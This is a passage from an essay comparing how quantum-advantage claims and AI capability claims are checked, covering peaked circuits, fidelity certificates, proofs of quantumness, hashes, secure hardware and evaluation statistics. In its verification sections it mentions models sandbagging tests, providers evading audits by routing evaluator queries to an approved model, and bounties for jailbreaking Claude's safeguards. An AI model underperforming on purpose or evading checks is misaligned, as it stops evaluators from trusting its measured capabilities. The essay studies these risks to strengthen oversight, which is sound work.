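| IBM quantum chip | 0.824 | 0.673 |
| Random sampling on one Apple computer | 0.808 | 0.614 |
| Tensor network with belief propagation | 0.822 | 0.874 |

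All three methods agree to within about 2 percent on the small circuit. On the large one, the highest value is 42 percent above the lowest, and the two classical values are further from each other than either is from the chip's. Provable error bars would help show which value to trust, and the tracker's rules require them for this kind of problem. But before July 2026, none of the 14 logged results had any.

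IBM, which sells quantum computers, helps run the tracker, and this affects what it covers. The tracker accepts three kinds of problem, which match the kinds of validation that Lanes and colleagues at IBM and Pasqal proposed. Ordinary random circuit sampling, the main evidence for the advantage claims of Google, USTC and Quantinuum, doesn't fit any of them. None of these three organisations was among the 18 participants that the Quantum Advantage Tracker's *Benchmarking quantum advantage* listed before July 2026, though some entries used Quantinuum's hardware. Participating organisations also supply reviewers. The tracker is therefore useful for following particular disputes, but it doesn't reliably show which group is ahead.

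### What a peaked circuit is

The tracker's best-known reversal involves peaked circuits, which Aaronson and Zhang proposed in *On verifiable quantum advantage with peaked circuit sampling* (2024). An ordinary random circuit on 56 qubits spreads its output over 72 million billion possible strings. A peaked circuit looks random but returns one string far more often than any other. The person who builds the circuit knows that string, so they can check a quantum computer's answer just by comparing the two.

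*Heuristic Quantum Advantage with Peaked Circuits* (Gharibyan, Mullath and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits that the start-up BlueQubit built to return one string, the peak, 10 percent of the time. Noise weakens the peak but doesn't hide it. On a circuit with 1,917 two-qubit gates, Quantinuum's H2 computer returned the right string 17 times in 2,000 runs. If the output had been pure noise, the chance of any two runs returning the same string would have been about one in 36 billion.

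BlueQubit's team started with a short peaked circuit, which is easy to simulate. To make it harder, they inserted a long block of gates followed by a second block that reverses its effect. Anyone simulating the circuit could skip both blocks if they noticed this, so the team disguised them by altering the gates and shuffling the qubits.

The team had no proof that the disguise would work. They compared their approach to the RSA factoring challenge, where years of failed attempts by outsiders built confidence that factoring large numbers is hard. They published their circuits and invited anyone to find the peaks.

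### From 3.2 million years to an hour

IBM's post gives most of this timeline:

| Date | Event | Quantum time | Classical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2025 | BlueQubit publishes its result on Quantinuum's H2 | About 2 hours | 3.2 million years (extrapolated) |
| Nov 2025 | An IBM chip runs circuits with about 4,000 gates and shows hints of a lead, but a classical method from IBM overtakes it within days | Minutes | Less than the quantum time |
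| Dec 2025 | The IBM chip, better calibrated, solves circuits with 5,000 gates | Under 12 minutes | Almost 4 months (estimated, BlueQubit's methods) |
| Feb 2026 | New classical methods solve BlueQubit's circuits | Unchanged | Between an hour and a few seconds |

The figure of 3.2 million years comes from IBM's account of BlueQubit's estimate. Gharibyan and colleagues wrote in their paper that the largest circuit would take "years" on a supercomputer, and about 300 million hours (34,000 years) with one tensor-network method, if the problem even fit in memory. They extrapolated from circuits with up to about 700 gates to one with 2,000, and called the tensor-network figure a rough estimate.

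Kremer and Dupuis (2026) solved the 1,917-gate circuit in 4,059 seconds on a single GPU, as they describe in *Efficient Classical Simulation of Heuristic Peaked Quantum Circuits*. That is 25 billion times faster than the estimated 3.2 million years, and about 270 million times faster than the lower estimate. Google's estimate for Sycamore fell by a factor of about 4 billion, but that took almost five years.

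Their program starts in the middle of the circuit, where the two blocks meet, and works outwards in both directions so that matching gates cancel. BlueQubit had tried this, but the shuffled qubits made the program's tables unmanageably large. Kremer and Dupuis added a step that tries swapping neighbouring qubits and keeps any swap that makes the tables smaller. Repeating this step gradually undoes the shuffle, even though the program has no record of the original shuffle.

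Openness helped in at least three ways. The circuits were public, so Kremer and Dupuis could work on the exact problem. BlueQubit had described an attack that failed, which gave them a starting point. And a challenger can tell when an attack has worked, because one string appears much more often than the others. In their attack it made up about 110 of 1,000 samples, close to the 10 percent BlueQubit had designed for. Kremer and Dupuis then released their own code.

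Kremer and Dupuis work at IBM, which competes with Quantinuum, but IBM also logged a classical result that was faster than its own chip. For a circuit with 49 qubits and 4,020 gates, the Quantum Advantage Tracker lists 633 seconds on the chip plus 197 seconds of classical processing. BlueQubit's classical method took 2,400 seconds, and IBM's took 38 seconds.

The reversal applies to this way of building peaked circuits, not necessarily to others. Kremer and Dupuis expect that better disguises could slow their program, perhaps enough for a quantum computer to be faster again. But they argue that the mirrored blocks create a basic weakness, because the structure that guarantees a peak also lets the two halves cancel. They suggest building circuits whose peak is the answer to a problem that is hard for other reasons.

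### Since IBM's July 2026 announcements

IBM put its three July claims on the tracker and invited others to test them. PostQuantum's *IBM Declares a "Quantum Advantage Era." The Three Papers Make Different Claims* (2026) concludes that the evidence varies. The sampling experiment by IBM and the University of Chicago has a certified fidelity and theoretical arguments for its difficulty. The other two claims rest more on the failure of the classical methods the teams tried.

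The sampling experiment drew the fastest reply. It used 70 qubits in a line and 70 layers of two-qubit gates, and the experimenters had added 468 special gates to defeat simulators that exploit Clifford circuits. In *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026) started at one end of the line of qubits and worked along it instead of following the circuit forward in time, so the amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of special gates. Their method's largest table has 2^35 entries, while the contraction order found by IBM's search required a table with 2^43.

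Manabe and colleagues used 256 GPUs to calculate the probabilities of all 2,051 published strings in 37 minutes. They estimated that imitating the device's noisy output would take 10.6 minutes, compared with 16.1 minutes on the quantum computer. Their calculation also supported IBM's claim about the device, giving an estimated fidelity of 0.35, above the minimum of 0.284 that IBM had certified.

The experimenters responded by joining the ends of the line into a ring, which has no end for the method to start from. The largest table for the new 64-qubit circuit would have 2^64 entries. The revised paper, *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026), lists the challengers' institutions, the Singapore University of Technology and Design and NVIDIA, alongside IBM and the University of Chicago. Manabe and colleagues judged the new circuit to be beyond the exact methods they considered,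 but by November Qiu and colleagues had matched it on eight GPUs.

Working with critics can improve an experiment, but critics who become co-authors are no longer independent challengers. Qiu and colleagues' later result shows why a claimant still needs rivals outside the collaboration.

The other two July claims had already drawn on outside criticism. *Resolving Structure in Prethermal Floquet Dynamics with Precision Quantum Computation* (2026), from the company Qedma, thanks Joseph Tindall for feedback on classical simulations posted to the tracker. Tindall had led the first replies to IBM's 2023 claim and to D-Wave's claim. Algorithmiq's problem had been on the tracker for about eight months when IBM (2026) announced the result. Q-CTRL's claim, also on the tracker in July, lost the rest of its speed advantage in August.

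### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error.

Open challenge suits mathematics because a proof contains everything a reader needs to check it. Nobody needs to run the model or trust OpenAI, and publishing a proof is usually harmless. The Xena Project's article *...and the proof is checked in Lean* reports that about 45 percent of the papers came with code that proof-checking software can verify. For those roughly 325 papers, readers mainly have to confirm that the code states the right problem. The other 400 or so need closer reading. The three withdrawals therefore reflect only the errors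 that came to light within a day, not the overall error rate.

The manuscripts are better evidence about the mathematics than about the model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. That implies results on about 9 percent of them. Outsiders can't repeat the test without the model. They also can't tell how many of the remaining problems it could have solved with more time or better prompts.

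### Where open challenge fails for dangerous capabilities

Evidence of a dangerous capability can be dangerous to publish. A working exploit for an unpatched flaw helps attackers as much as it helps reviewers. With software, the problem is often temporary, because a developer can publish the details after users have installed a fix. A procedure for making a pathogen stays dangerous, so delaying publication doesn't solve the problem. Challengers face the same difficulty, because they might refute a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability by getting it to write instructions that nobody should publish.

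Outsiders also often lack access to the system they need. Quantum challengers can work from circuits and strings because they are trying to match the device with their own computers. Anyone trying to refute a claim that an AI model *can't* do something needs the model itself, without its safeguards and with enough computing time. The public version isn't enough if the developer tested a different one. The developer may also retire the model, whereas anyone can still download Google's strings from 2019.

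Finally, challengers need a reason to do the work. A physicist who beats a quantum computer gets a publication, and a rival company that does so gets good publicity. A researcher who spends 200 hours failing to get a model to do something dangerous has little to publish, even though that failure is useful evidence. AI could reduce the labour needed. *QSim-Arena* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that read new papers on quantum simulation and combine their techniques into new classical and quantum methods. The system accepts a method only if it reproduces a known result and passes a check by an agent that didn't write it. Similar agents could keep testing AI developers' claims, though only where someone gives them access.

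Some open challenge is still possible despite these obstacles. Anthropic published details of the patched OpenBSD and FreeBSD flaws that Mythos Preview had found, and within days outsiders tested cheaper models on the same code. The outsiders couldn't run Mythos Preview, but they could challenge the baseline. Developers could prepare for such challenges by choosing several patched flaws or harmless laboratory tasks as public examples. They would need to explain how they chose the examples, since easy ones would make the baseline look too strong and unusually hard ones would make it look too weak.

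### Bounties

A bounty partly solves the problem of motivation by paying outsiders for what they find. In early 2025, Anthropic reported on a bounty of up to $15,000 for a single method of getting a protected Claude model to answer ten forbidden questions. Together, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on it without success. Anthropic held a public follow-up that February with a version that refused fewer harmless requests, and four of 339 participants got through all eight levels.

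Both contests tested the safeguards, not the underlying ability. A model that refuses all dangerous requests may still be able to carry them out, and a thief who copies the model could remove the safeguards. A bounty that tests the ability has to give participants the model without safeguards, so such a bounty is unsuitable for the general public.

The size of the prize also affects who will try. Suppose a serious attempt takes 100 hours, the challenger's time is worth $100 an hour, and the chance of success is 5 percent. The prize would have to be $200,000 for the challenger to break even on average. A $15,000 prize makes financial sense only for someone who expects at least a two-in-three chance of success. It will mostly attract people who enjoy the challenge, so an unclaimed prize is not strong evidence that the model is safe. Paying a fixed fee for every well-documented attempt, plus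 a bonus for success, would also produce a record of failed attempts.

### Closed challenge groups

A closed group of vetted researchers can work with evidence too dangerous to publish. They sign confidentiality agreements and get the unprotected model, the developer's test records and a secure place to work.

The obvious drawback of a confidential panel is that fewer people examine the task. In the Sycamore dispute, much of the progress came from Alibaba, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Sunway team. A confidential panel chosen by Google or the US government in 2019 would probably have included none of them. Panel members chosen by the developer may also hold back criticism because they want to be invited back.

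An organiser can include a model with a hidden ability that only the organiser knows about, to estimate how much a small group of teams is likely to miss. If each team working alone finds the ability 30 percent of the time, five teams will all miss it about 17 percent of the time (0.7 to the power of 5). The real figure is probably higher, because teams with similar training tend to try the same things.

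The group can still keep a public log, much like the tracker's, while a third-party evaluator holds the details. An entry might look like this (the figures are invented):

For example, a published claim might be that Model X (1 March 2027 version, safeguards off) takes over fewer than 2 in 100 hardened practice networks without help. The evaluator chose six teams to challenge it, including two from rival developers. The teams spent 1,900 hours and $240,000 of model use, and their best result was no successes in 300 attempts. The claim is still active, and the challenge remains open until 1 September.

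With no successes in 300 independent attempts, the true success rate is probably below 1 percent for the methods the teams used. If one team later found a method that worked 10 percent of the time, the evaluator could change the status to "superseded" without describing the method. The developer should not be able to veto that change, and would have to revise the claim or apply stronger safeguards.

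The challenge also has to last long enough. Kremer and Dupuis's approach appeared about four months after BlueQubit's claim, so a two-week review would have missed it. A developer that can't wait four months to release a model could let the group continue after the release, but a late discovery is much less useful if anyone can already download the model.

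## Checking a claimant who may cheat or must keep evidence secret

A panel of challengers can only judge the evidence it gets. A developer could give the panel a weaker model than the one it sells, and a quantum company could fabricate its measurements.

Hangleiter distinguishes two standards of trust. In the "trusted experimenter" setting, a physicist assumes that neither nature nor the person running the experiment is trying to fool anyone. Errors may be large and hard to find, but they don't adapt to the test. In the "untrusted quantum server" setting, a cryptographer assumes that the claimant knows the test and will fake whatever results are needed to pass it.

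Google's 2019 claim met only the physicist's standard. If Google had published random strings in place of real outputs from its hardest circuits, nobody could have proved the deception from the strings alone until Liu and colleagues scored them three years later. Nobody seriously suspected Google of this, and most readers of an AI developer's test report trust the developer in the same way. They have less reason to trust it when a product launch or a treaty depends on the result.

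### The IBM and University of Chicago certificate

The sampling experiment that IBM and the University of Chicago announced in July 2026 still requires an honest experimenter, but it assumes less about the machine than earlier ones did. It starts with a Clifford circuit, the restricted kind that classical computers can simulate. Such a circuit has many known measurements, called stabilizers, whose results are certain if the state is perfect. Averaging the results of randomly chosen stabilizers gives the fidelity, whatever the noise. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* reports that the team measured 80 stabilizers for the revised 64-qubit version, with 250,000 runs for each.

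Twelve extra qubits acted as error checks. The team kept only the runs in which no check signalled an error, about one in 2,600. The fidelity of those runs was 0.38.

A classical computer could do all of this too, so the team added 314 "T gates", which make the circuit hard to simulate. They placed them only where they wouldn't affect the checks. On IBM's hardware a T gate is just an adjustment to the timing of later pulses, so it should add no noise. The same errors should therefore occur, and the same runs should pass, with or without the T gates.

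The T gates can, however, make an undetected error more harmful. Under the team's noise model, each run of the Clifford circuit ends in either the right state or a completely wrong one. Of 1,000 runs that pass the checks, 380 are right. Simulations suggest that at most about 10 of those contain a harmless error. The T gates could make those 10 errors harmful, which would leave 370 runs right. The other 620 are already wrong, so they can't reduce the fidelity further. After allowing for statistical uncertainty, the team certified a fidelity of at least 0.349.

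The certificate tolerates strong, uneven and correlated noise, which can make XEB misleading. It assumes that the noise is the same in both circuits and consists of random, discrete errors, which the team encouraged by randomising the gates. According to the paper, the certificate would be invalid if the T gates had an error that the checks can't detect, or if the noise happened to match the structure of the whole circuit, but the team considers both unrealistic. They also measured the fidelity directly with 5 T gates and estimated it from XEB with 75, and neither value fell below the certified minimum.

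A dishonest company could pass these tests by simulating the Clifford circuit, writing down suitable stabilizer results, recording "no error" for every check, and handing over random strings as the output of the hard circuit. Hangleiter acknowledges that data passing tests of this kind are very easy to fake.

### Tests with a secret answer

A checker who doesn't trust the claimant can set a problem whose answer only the checker knows. Peaked circuits work this way, as does a 2009 scheme by Shepherd and Bremner that hides a pattern in the output of a simpler type of circuit. The checker can detect the pattern from a handful of output strings.

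The danger is that someone will find the secret by studying the circuit. This happened to BlueQubit's peaked circuits and, Hangleiter reports, to the 2009 scheme and a later variation on it. Of two newer proposals, one still takes exponential time to check, and the other relies on assumptions that few people have tested.

### A proof of quantumness, step by step

A proof of quantumness bases the secret on an established cryptographic problem. It uses a function in which pairs of inputs, called claws, give the same output. Finding a claw is easy with a secret key and infeasible without it (*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Quantumness*, 2026).

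Zhu, Kahanamoku-Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Proofs of Quantumness via Mid-Circuit Measurements*, used a function based on factoring. With very small numbers, it works like this:

1. The checker picks two secret primes, 3 and 7, and sends the quantum computer their product, 21.
2. The quantum computer prepares a superposition of the numbers from 0 to 10, squares them, and takes the remainder after division by 21. It measures only the remainder and reports it. Suppose it is 4. Both 2 and 5 give this remainder, since 2² = 4 and 5² = 25, so the computer now holds a superposition of 2 and 5.
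3. The checker uses the primes to work out 2 and 5, then picks one of two tests at random.
4. In the number test, the computer measures its number and has to report 2 or 5.
5. In the interference test, the checker names some of the number's bits. The computer records in a spare qubit whether their sum is odd or even, then measures the other qubits in a way that combines information about 2 and 5. The checker then chooses one of two ways to measure the spare qubit. Knowing both 2 and 5, the checker can calculate which result is more likely, and the computer passes if it reports that one.

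An ordinary computer could pick 5, report the remainder 4, and pass the number test every time. But the right answer to the interference test depends on both 2 and 5, and anyone who knows both can factor 21, because (5 − 2) × (5 + 2) = 3 × 7. If the product is too large to factor, an ordinary computer can't find both numbers. The quantum computer can't read them both out either, but its state depends on both.

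The computer has to report the remainder before it receives the choice of test. If an ordinary program could do well enough on both tests, someone could save its memory after step 2, run one test, restore the memory and run the other. The combined answers would reveal the factors. This method fails on a quantum computer because nobody can copy and restore an unknown quantum state.

A cheat will still pass some tests by luck. If a is the pass rate on the number test and b the pass rate on the interference test, an ordinary computer is limited, for large numbers, to

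> a + 4b ≤ 4

A cheat who always passes the number test can therefore pass at most 75 percent of the interference tests. A perfect quantum computer passes about 85 percent, for a total of 4.4.

Zhu and colleagues ran this protocol and a similar one on a trapped-ion computer, using up to 11 qubits. They beat the limit in every case except the one using the number 21, which needed the longest circuit. Anyone can factor numbers this small, so the experiment showed only that the procedure works. The team estimated that a real test would need about 1,600 qubits.

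Other researchers have tried to simplify these proofs. Brakerski, Koppula and colleagues (2020), in *Simpler Proofs of Quantumness*, reduced the exchange to one challenge and one response. *Experimental implementation of an efficient test of quantumness* (2022) reports a small run of a test without any back-and-forth. *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (2026) describes a way for the checker to hide which test is under way by sending one of two functions that look alike, so that only the checker knows which answers to expect.

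### Certified randomness

Certified randomness adds a deadline so that a checker can test an untrusted quantum computer with today's hardware. Someone buying random numbers, for a lottery for example, wants to know that the seller has just generated them, not copied them from an old list.

In *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025) sent random 56-qubit circuits over the internet to a Quantinuum computer and asked for one output string per circuit. Responses had to take less than 2.2 seconds on average. The Frontier supercomputer would take about 100 seconds to simulate one circuit exactly, so even a cheater with four Frontiers could do only about 9 percent of the work in time and would get an XEB score of about 0.09.

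The quantum computer returned 30,010 valid strings, and the team scored a random 1,522 of them. The XEB was 0.32, just above the pass mark of 0.30. The team calculated that at least 1,297 of the strings must have come from a quantum computer, even if the seller had four Frontier supercomputers and a perfect quantum computer and faked as many strings as possible. That guaranteed 71,313 bits of randomness, or about one bit per second.

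The scoring took as much computation as the entire Frontier supercomputer can do in 42 hours. The guarantee also covers only cheats who mix genuine quantum samples with samples simulated by known methods. A new method of approximate simulation that needed much less computation could invalidate the guarantee.

*Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states* (2025) describes a stricter deadline. Quantinuum's Helios computer kept its quantum state intact for about 0.9 seconds, and the client revealed how to measure it only milliseconds before the measurement, so a cheater would have had almost no time to use that information.

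### What the quantum tests cost

The tests that require the least trust need hardware nobody has yet. They need logical qubits, each of which combines many physical qubits so that errors can be corrected. The estimates for the last two rows come from *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits* (Khattar, Shutty and colleagues, 2025, updated November 2026).

| Test | What the checker has to believe | Hardware | Largest run |
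|---|---|---|---|
| XEB with extrapolation | The data are honest, and noise is no worse on the hardest circuits | 53 to 98 physical qubits | Full size |
| IBM and Chicago certificate | The data are honest, and the T gates don't change the noise | 76 physical qubits | Full size |
| Certified randomness | Nobody has a much faster simulation | 56 physical qubits, plus supercomputers | Full size |
| Peaked circuits | Nobody can find the peak by studying the circuit | 56 physical qubits | Full size, then broken |
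| Proof of quantumness | Factoring is hard | At least 1,583 logical qubits, for 363 rounds | 11 physical qubits |
| Factoring a 1,024-bit number | Factoring is hard | 742 logical qubits | Not yet run at this size |

Khattar and colleagues propose a less demanding test, in which the computer looks for a polynomial that meets as many of 4,095 conditions as possible. Anyone can check the answer by counting the conditions it meets. They estimate a quantum computer would need about 800,000 physical qubits and six hours. But researchers have studied this problem much less than factoring, and the team had to develop a new classical attack to find out how hard it is.

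### AI results that carry their own proof

Evaluators can also use a secret answer to test whether an AI model can break into computers. They put a random code in a file on a server, where only the administrator can read it, and give the developer only the server's address. If the code is too long to guess and the server doesn't accidentally expose it, returning the code proves that a break-in succeeded. The developer doesn't have to show anyone the model.

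The factors of a large number and a machine-checked theorem are just as easy to verify. The evaluator should choose the number, though, because a developer could create one by multiplying two primes it already knows.

Such results prove that someone did the task, but not that a model did it alone. A human hacker could have retrieved the code, and a mathematician could have written the proof. Similarly, a proof of quantumness shows that the claimant has access to a quantum computer, but not whose it is. A deadline can help here too. If the evaluator provides 50 new servers at once and allows one hour, a few human experts probably couldn't break into them all, while a developer could run 50 copies of its model.

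### Committing to a secret with a hash

A developer that has found an unpatched software flaw can't safely publish it, but can prove later that it already knew about the flaw. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code. With the common hash function SHA-256, the code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an arbitrary file from its code, or to make two files with the same code.

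Suppose a developer writes this report (the details are invented):

> Report 17. A message longer than 96 bytes overwrites memory in the login routine of Program Y. Random key: [32 random characters]

On 1 March the developer publishes only the hash, in a public log that it can't edit. In June, after users have installed a fix, it publishes the report. Anyone can then hash the text to confirm that the developer had this report on 1 March. The random key stops outsiders from finding out the contents early by hashing likely descriptions until one matches.

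Anthropic published hashes like this for some of Mythos Preview's findings. These hashes can't show that the flaws are serious or that a model found them without help.

A developer could also publish 1,000 hashes, mostly of worthless reports, and later reveal only the 50 that turned out to be right. To prevent this, an evaluator can choose which reports the developer has to reveal, in confidence if necessary. If a fifth of the reports are worthless, a random sample of 20 has about a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them.

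### Is the tested model the one people use?

A hash can also identify a model. The developer hashes the file of weights (the numbers training produced), along with the instructions, tools and safety filters used in the test. But an outsider sending questions over the internet can't see which files are running.

An easy check is to ask the tested and released versions of a model the same questions many times and compare how often each answer appears. In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin used this method on companies offering Meta's Llama models. At 11 of 31 services, the answers differed measurably from those of the weights Meta had published. This check meets the physicist's standard, but a provider that recognised the evaluator's questions could evade it by sending them to the approved model and everyone else's to another.

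Secure hardware can meet a stricter standard. Some processors can run a program in encrypted memory that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The processor hashes what it has loaded and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built in. An evaluator can load secret questions while the developer loads secret weights, and each side sees only the score and the signed hash. If the public service later provides a matching signed hash, it is running the same model.

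In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a prototype called Attestable Audits that ran standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1 in this way. That year, Chrapek and colleagues measured a slowdown of only 4 to 8 percent on Nvidia's H100 GPUs.

The weak point is that the developer usually owns the machine. In October 2025, an attack called TEE.fail used less than $1,000 of equipment to read memory traffic and extract signing keys from fully updated Intel servers. Someone with such a key can sign false statements about what a machine is running. If a developer or state might cheat, the hardware should therefore be kept where they can't tamper with it.

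A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a computation was correct. It reveals nothing else about the computation and doesn't require trust in the hardware. A developer publishes a commitment to its weights, similar to a hash, then proves that a model with those weights gave certain answers to certain questions. South and colleagues showed in 2024 how to prove benchmark scores this way. Users can later ask for proof that an answer came from the same weights.

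The drawback is that these proofs take a lot of computation. In 2025, zkGPT took just under 25 seconds to prove one run of GPT-2, a very small model from 2019. In 2024, zkLLM took up to 15 minutes on one GPU for a model with 13 billion parameters, processing about 2,000 tokens at a time. At that rate, proving 1,000 short questions would take one GPU about ten days, which is feasible. But a model 50 times as large might process 2 million tokens while attacking a practice network. If proving time grows in proportion to model size and number of tokens, proving that single attempt would take one GPU more than a year. For long agent tasks, secure hardware looks more practical.

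### Proving that an ability is missing

These methods can catch a claimant who exaggerates, but not one who holds back. The owner of a powerful quantum computer could fail a proof of quantumness on purpose by answering at random, so no government would accept a failed test as proof that a rival can't break its codes. Similarly, if a model or its developer is sandbagging, a zero-knowledge proof will correctly confirm a misleadingly low score.

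Hashes and secure hardware can still support a claim that a model lacks an ability. They can show which model the evaluators tested and that nobody has since altered the record of failed attempts. Those failures are stronger evidence the harder the evaluators tried to make the model succeed.

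## Checking a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability

The claims "no classical method can do this" and "this model cannot do that" are both universal negatives, so failed attempts can support them, but one success is enough to refute either.

Claims of this kind have a mixed record in quantum computing. LaRose lists eleven advantage claims. Experts had looked for faster classical methods in every case, but within about five years, by the end of 2024, other researchers had refuted two of the claims outright, weakly refuted four and challenged two.

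### Tang's algorithm and what can be proved

In 2017 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products to users. It was exponentially faster than any classical algorithm then known, because those had to read the whole table of users and products. Tang (2018) explains in *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* that it was hard to believe any classical method could avoid this.

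Tang was trying to prove that no algorithm for an ordinary computer could make recommendations about as fast as the quantum algorithm, but found one that could. The quantum algorithm needs its data stored in a special structure so that it can load the data quickly. Tang realised that the same structure lets an ordinary computer pick entries at random, with larger entries more likely to be picked, and that a small sample picked this way is enough to make a recommendation.

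*Vast World of Quantum Advantage* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example of the trick. For the lists (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives 0.96. A program can estimate this sum by picking a position at random, using the squares of the first list's entries (0.36 and 0.64) as the probabilities, and then dividing the second list's entry at that position by the first list's. Each pick gives 1.33 or 0.75, and the average over many picks approaches 0.96. About 10,000 picks reduce the error to around 0.01, even if the lists have billions of entries.

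The earlier comparison gave the quantum computer, but not the classical one, data stored in a convenient form. Evaluators can make the same mistake with an AI model, for example by testing it without tools that any attacker would have.

Tang's algorithm was too slow to use because its running time grew with the 24th power of one measure of the data's complexity. For related problems, such as solving systems of equations, later researchers got the power down to four. *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues, 2026) proved that the power can't go meaningfully lower in the worst case. If the complexity measure is 100, a quantum computer needs roughly 100 data look-ups and a classical one roughly 100 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The AI model GPT-6.1 Sol discovered the paper's main result.

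Researchers can sometimes prove that no method can do a task, if they define the task, the access to data and the allowed resources exactly. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (2026) proves that, for certain data-analysis tasks, a classical machine needs exponentially more memory than a quantum one, even with unlimited time. For AI models, such proofs seem to be available only in trivial cases, such as showing that a model can't reliably state a long random password it has no way of learning. Nobody knows how to prove that no prompt, tool or extra training would let a model build a weapon.

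It can also be hard to predict which claims will survive. Huang and colleagues prove that no classical algorithm can efficiently determine, for every circuit, whether running it on a quantum computer would beat Pauli propagation, a common classical simulation method. The proof assumes that quantum computers can efficiently solve some problems that classical ones can't. A quantum computer can determine whether it beats Pauli propagation by running the circuit and checking whether the classical method's results agree.

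The theorem covers only one classical method, and it doesn't rule out good predictions about particular circuits. Huang and colleagues point out that it is even harder to predict an advantage over every classical method, including those not yet invented. No such theorem exists for AI models, but evaluators are in a similar position in practice, because they mostly learn what a model can do by running it.

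### HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message came from the holder of a secret key. Its designers published it in 2022, and it became a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. After two rounds of expert review over two years, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advanced HAWK and eight other candidates to the third round in May 2026. In a statement quoted in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), however, NIST warned that HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions" needed a fuller understanding.

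On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The supervising researcher did not specialize in this kind of cryptography and mostly advised on project management.

HAWK's secret key is a hidden transformation between two lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, describe how the attack uses a symmetry of the lattice to replace the search for the key with searches in a lattice of about half the dimension. The Hacker News (2026) gives the effect on each version:

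| Version | Work to break it, before | After | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a practice target | 2^64 | 2^38 | Full attack, expected to take 3 hours 42 minutes on a 96-core server |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | Estimate |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | Estimate |

The two larger versions, the ones proposed for use, are still impractical to break. But the designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK the next day, because the obvious repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would have made it uncompetitive.

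Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had already shown in *HAWK* that an attacker who knew a symmetry of this kind could halve the number of security bits. This was a warning, but nobody knew of a usable symmetry, so HAWK was still considered unbroken. An evaluator who learns that a model would succeed if it could get past one particular obstacle should treat that as a similar warning.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, but NIST still listed HAWK as a candidate until 29 July. That delay was due to responsible disclosure. A criminal who finds a way to misuse an AI model has no reason to disclose it at all, so a claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability can be false for a long time before its author finds out.

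### What a run of failures shows

Suppose a model fails a test 60 times in a row. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 60 failures is (1 − p)^60. When p is 5 percent, that chance is also about 5 percent, so an evaluator can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 5 percent. For n attempts without a success, the upper limit on the rate at the same confidence is roughly 3/n.

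| True success rate | Chance of no success in 60 tries | Chance of at least one success in 300 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 55% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 26% |

A model that succeeds at a dangerous task 1 percent of the time will, more often than not, fail every try in a 60-try test, but an attacker who can make 300 tries has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. This matters most in hacking, where attackers can run many copies and can tell when one has worked.

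Ruling out such an attacker by testing alone takes many tries. The attacker's chance of any success in 300 tries is below 5 percent only if the success rate per try is below about 0.017 percent. Showing that with 95 percent confidence takes about 17,500 tries without a success, 58 times as many as the attacker makes. Evaluations commonly try each task five times, and five failures rule out only success rates above 45 percent.

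The attempts also have to be independent. Suppose a model can reliably do one in ten tasks of some kind and never does the rest. If an evaluator tries six tasks of this kind ten times each, the 60 attempts are in effect only six, because repeating a task adds almost no information. The chance of seeing no success is 0.9^6, or 53 percent. Trying 60 different tasks would probably have revealed the ability.

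The reasons the attempts failed can be more informative than the number of failures. A month before Anthropic's announcement, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) had described a different and potentially far more damaging attack that relied on four unproven assumptions. The attack makes random guesses until one passes a mathematical test. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) tried it with help from AI models. On a very small version of the problem, 17 of 2,467 guesses passed, and on a version twice the size, none of 51 did.

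Those 51 failures show very little by themselves, because there would have been a 70 percent chance of 51 failures in a row even if the success rate hadn't fallen. The convincing evidence was a roughly 360-fold rise in a number that governs how rarely a guess passes, far more than Cong Ling and the attack's co-authors had assumed. Ling later accepted that the assumption was wrong.

Evaluators rarely have such a clear explanation for an AI model's failures, but they can record where each attempt stopped. AISI did this in April 2026 when Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a practice network with industrial controls. The model got stuck in the office computers, so AISI warned that the result didn't show it was bad at attacking industrial systems. A newer version of the model completed the network the following month.

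Partial progress can also give warning. AISI ran seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on its 32-step network attack, and none of them finished. A pass-or-fail test would have given all seven the same score, but with the same budget, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for the oldest model to 9.8 for the newest. The best single run with any budget reached 22. In April, Mythos Preview completed all 32.

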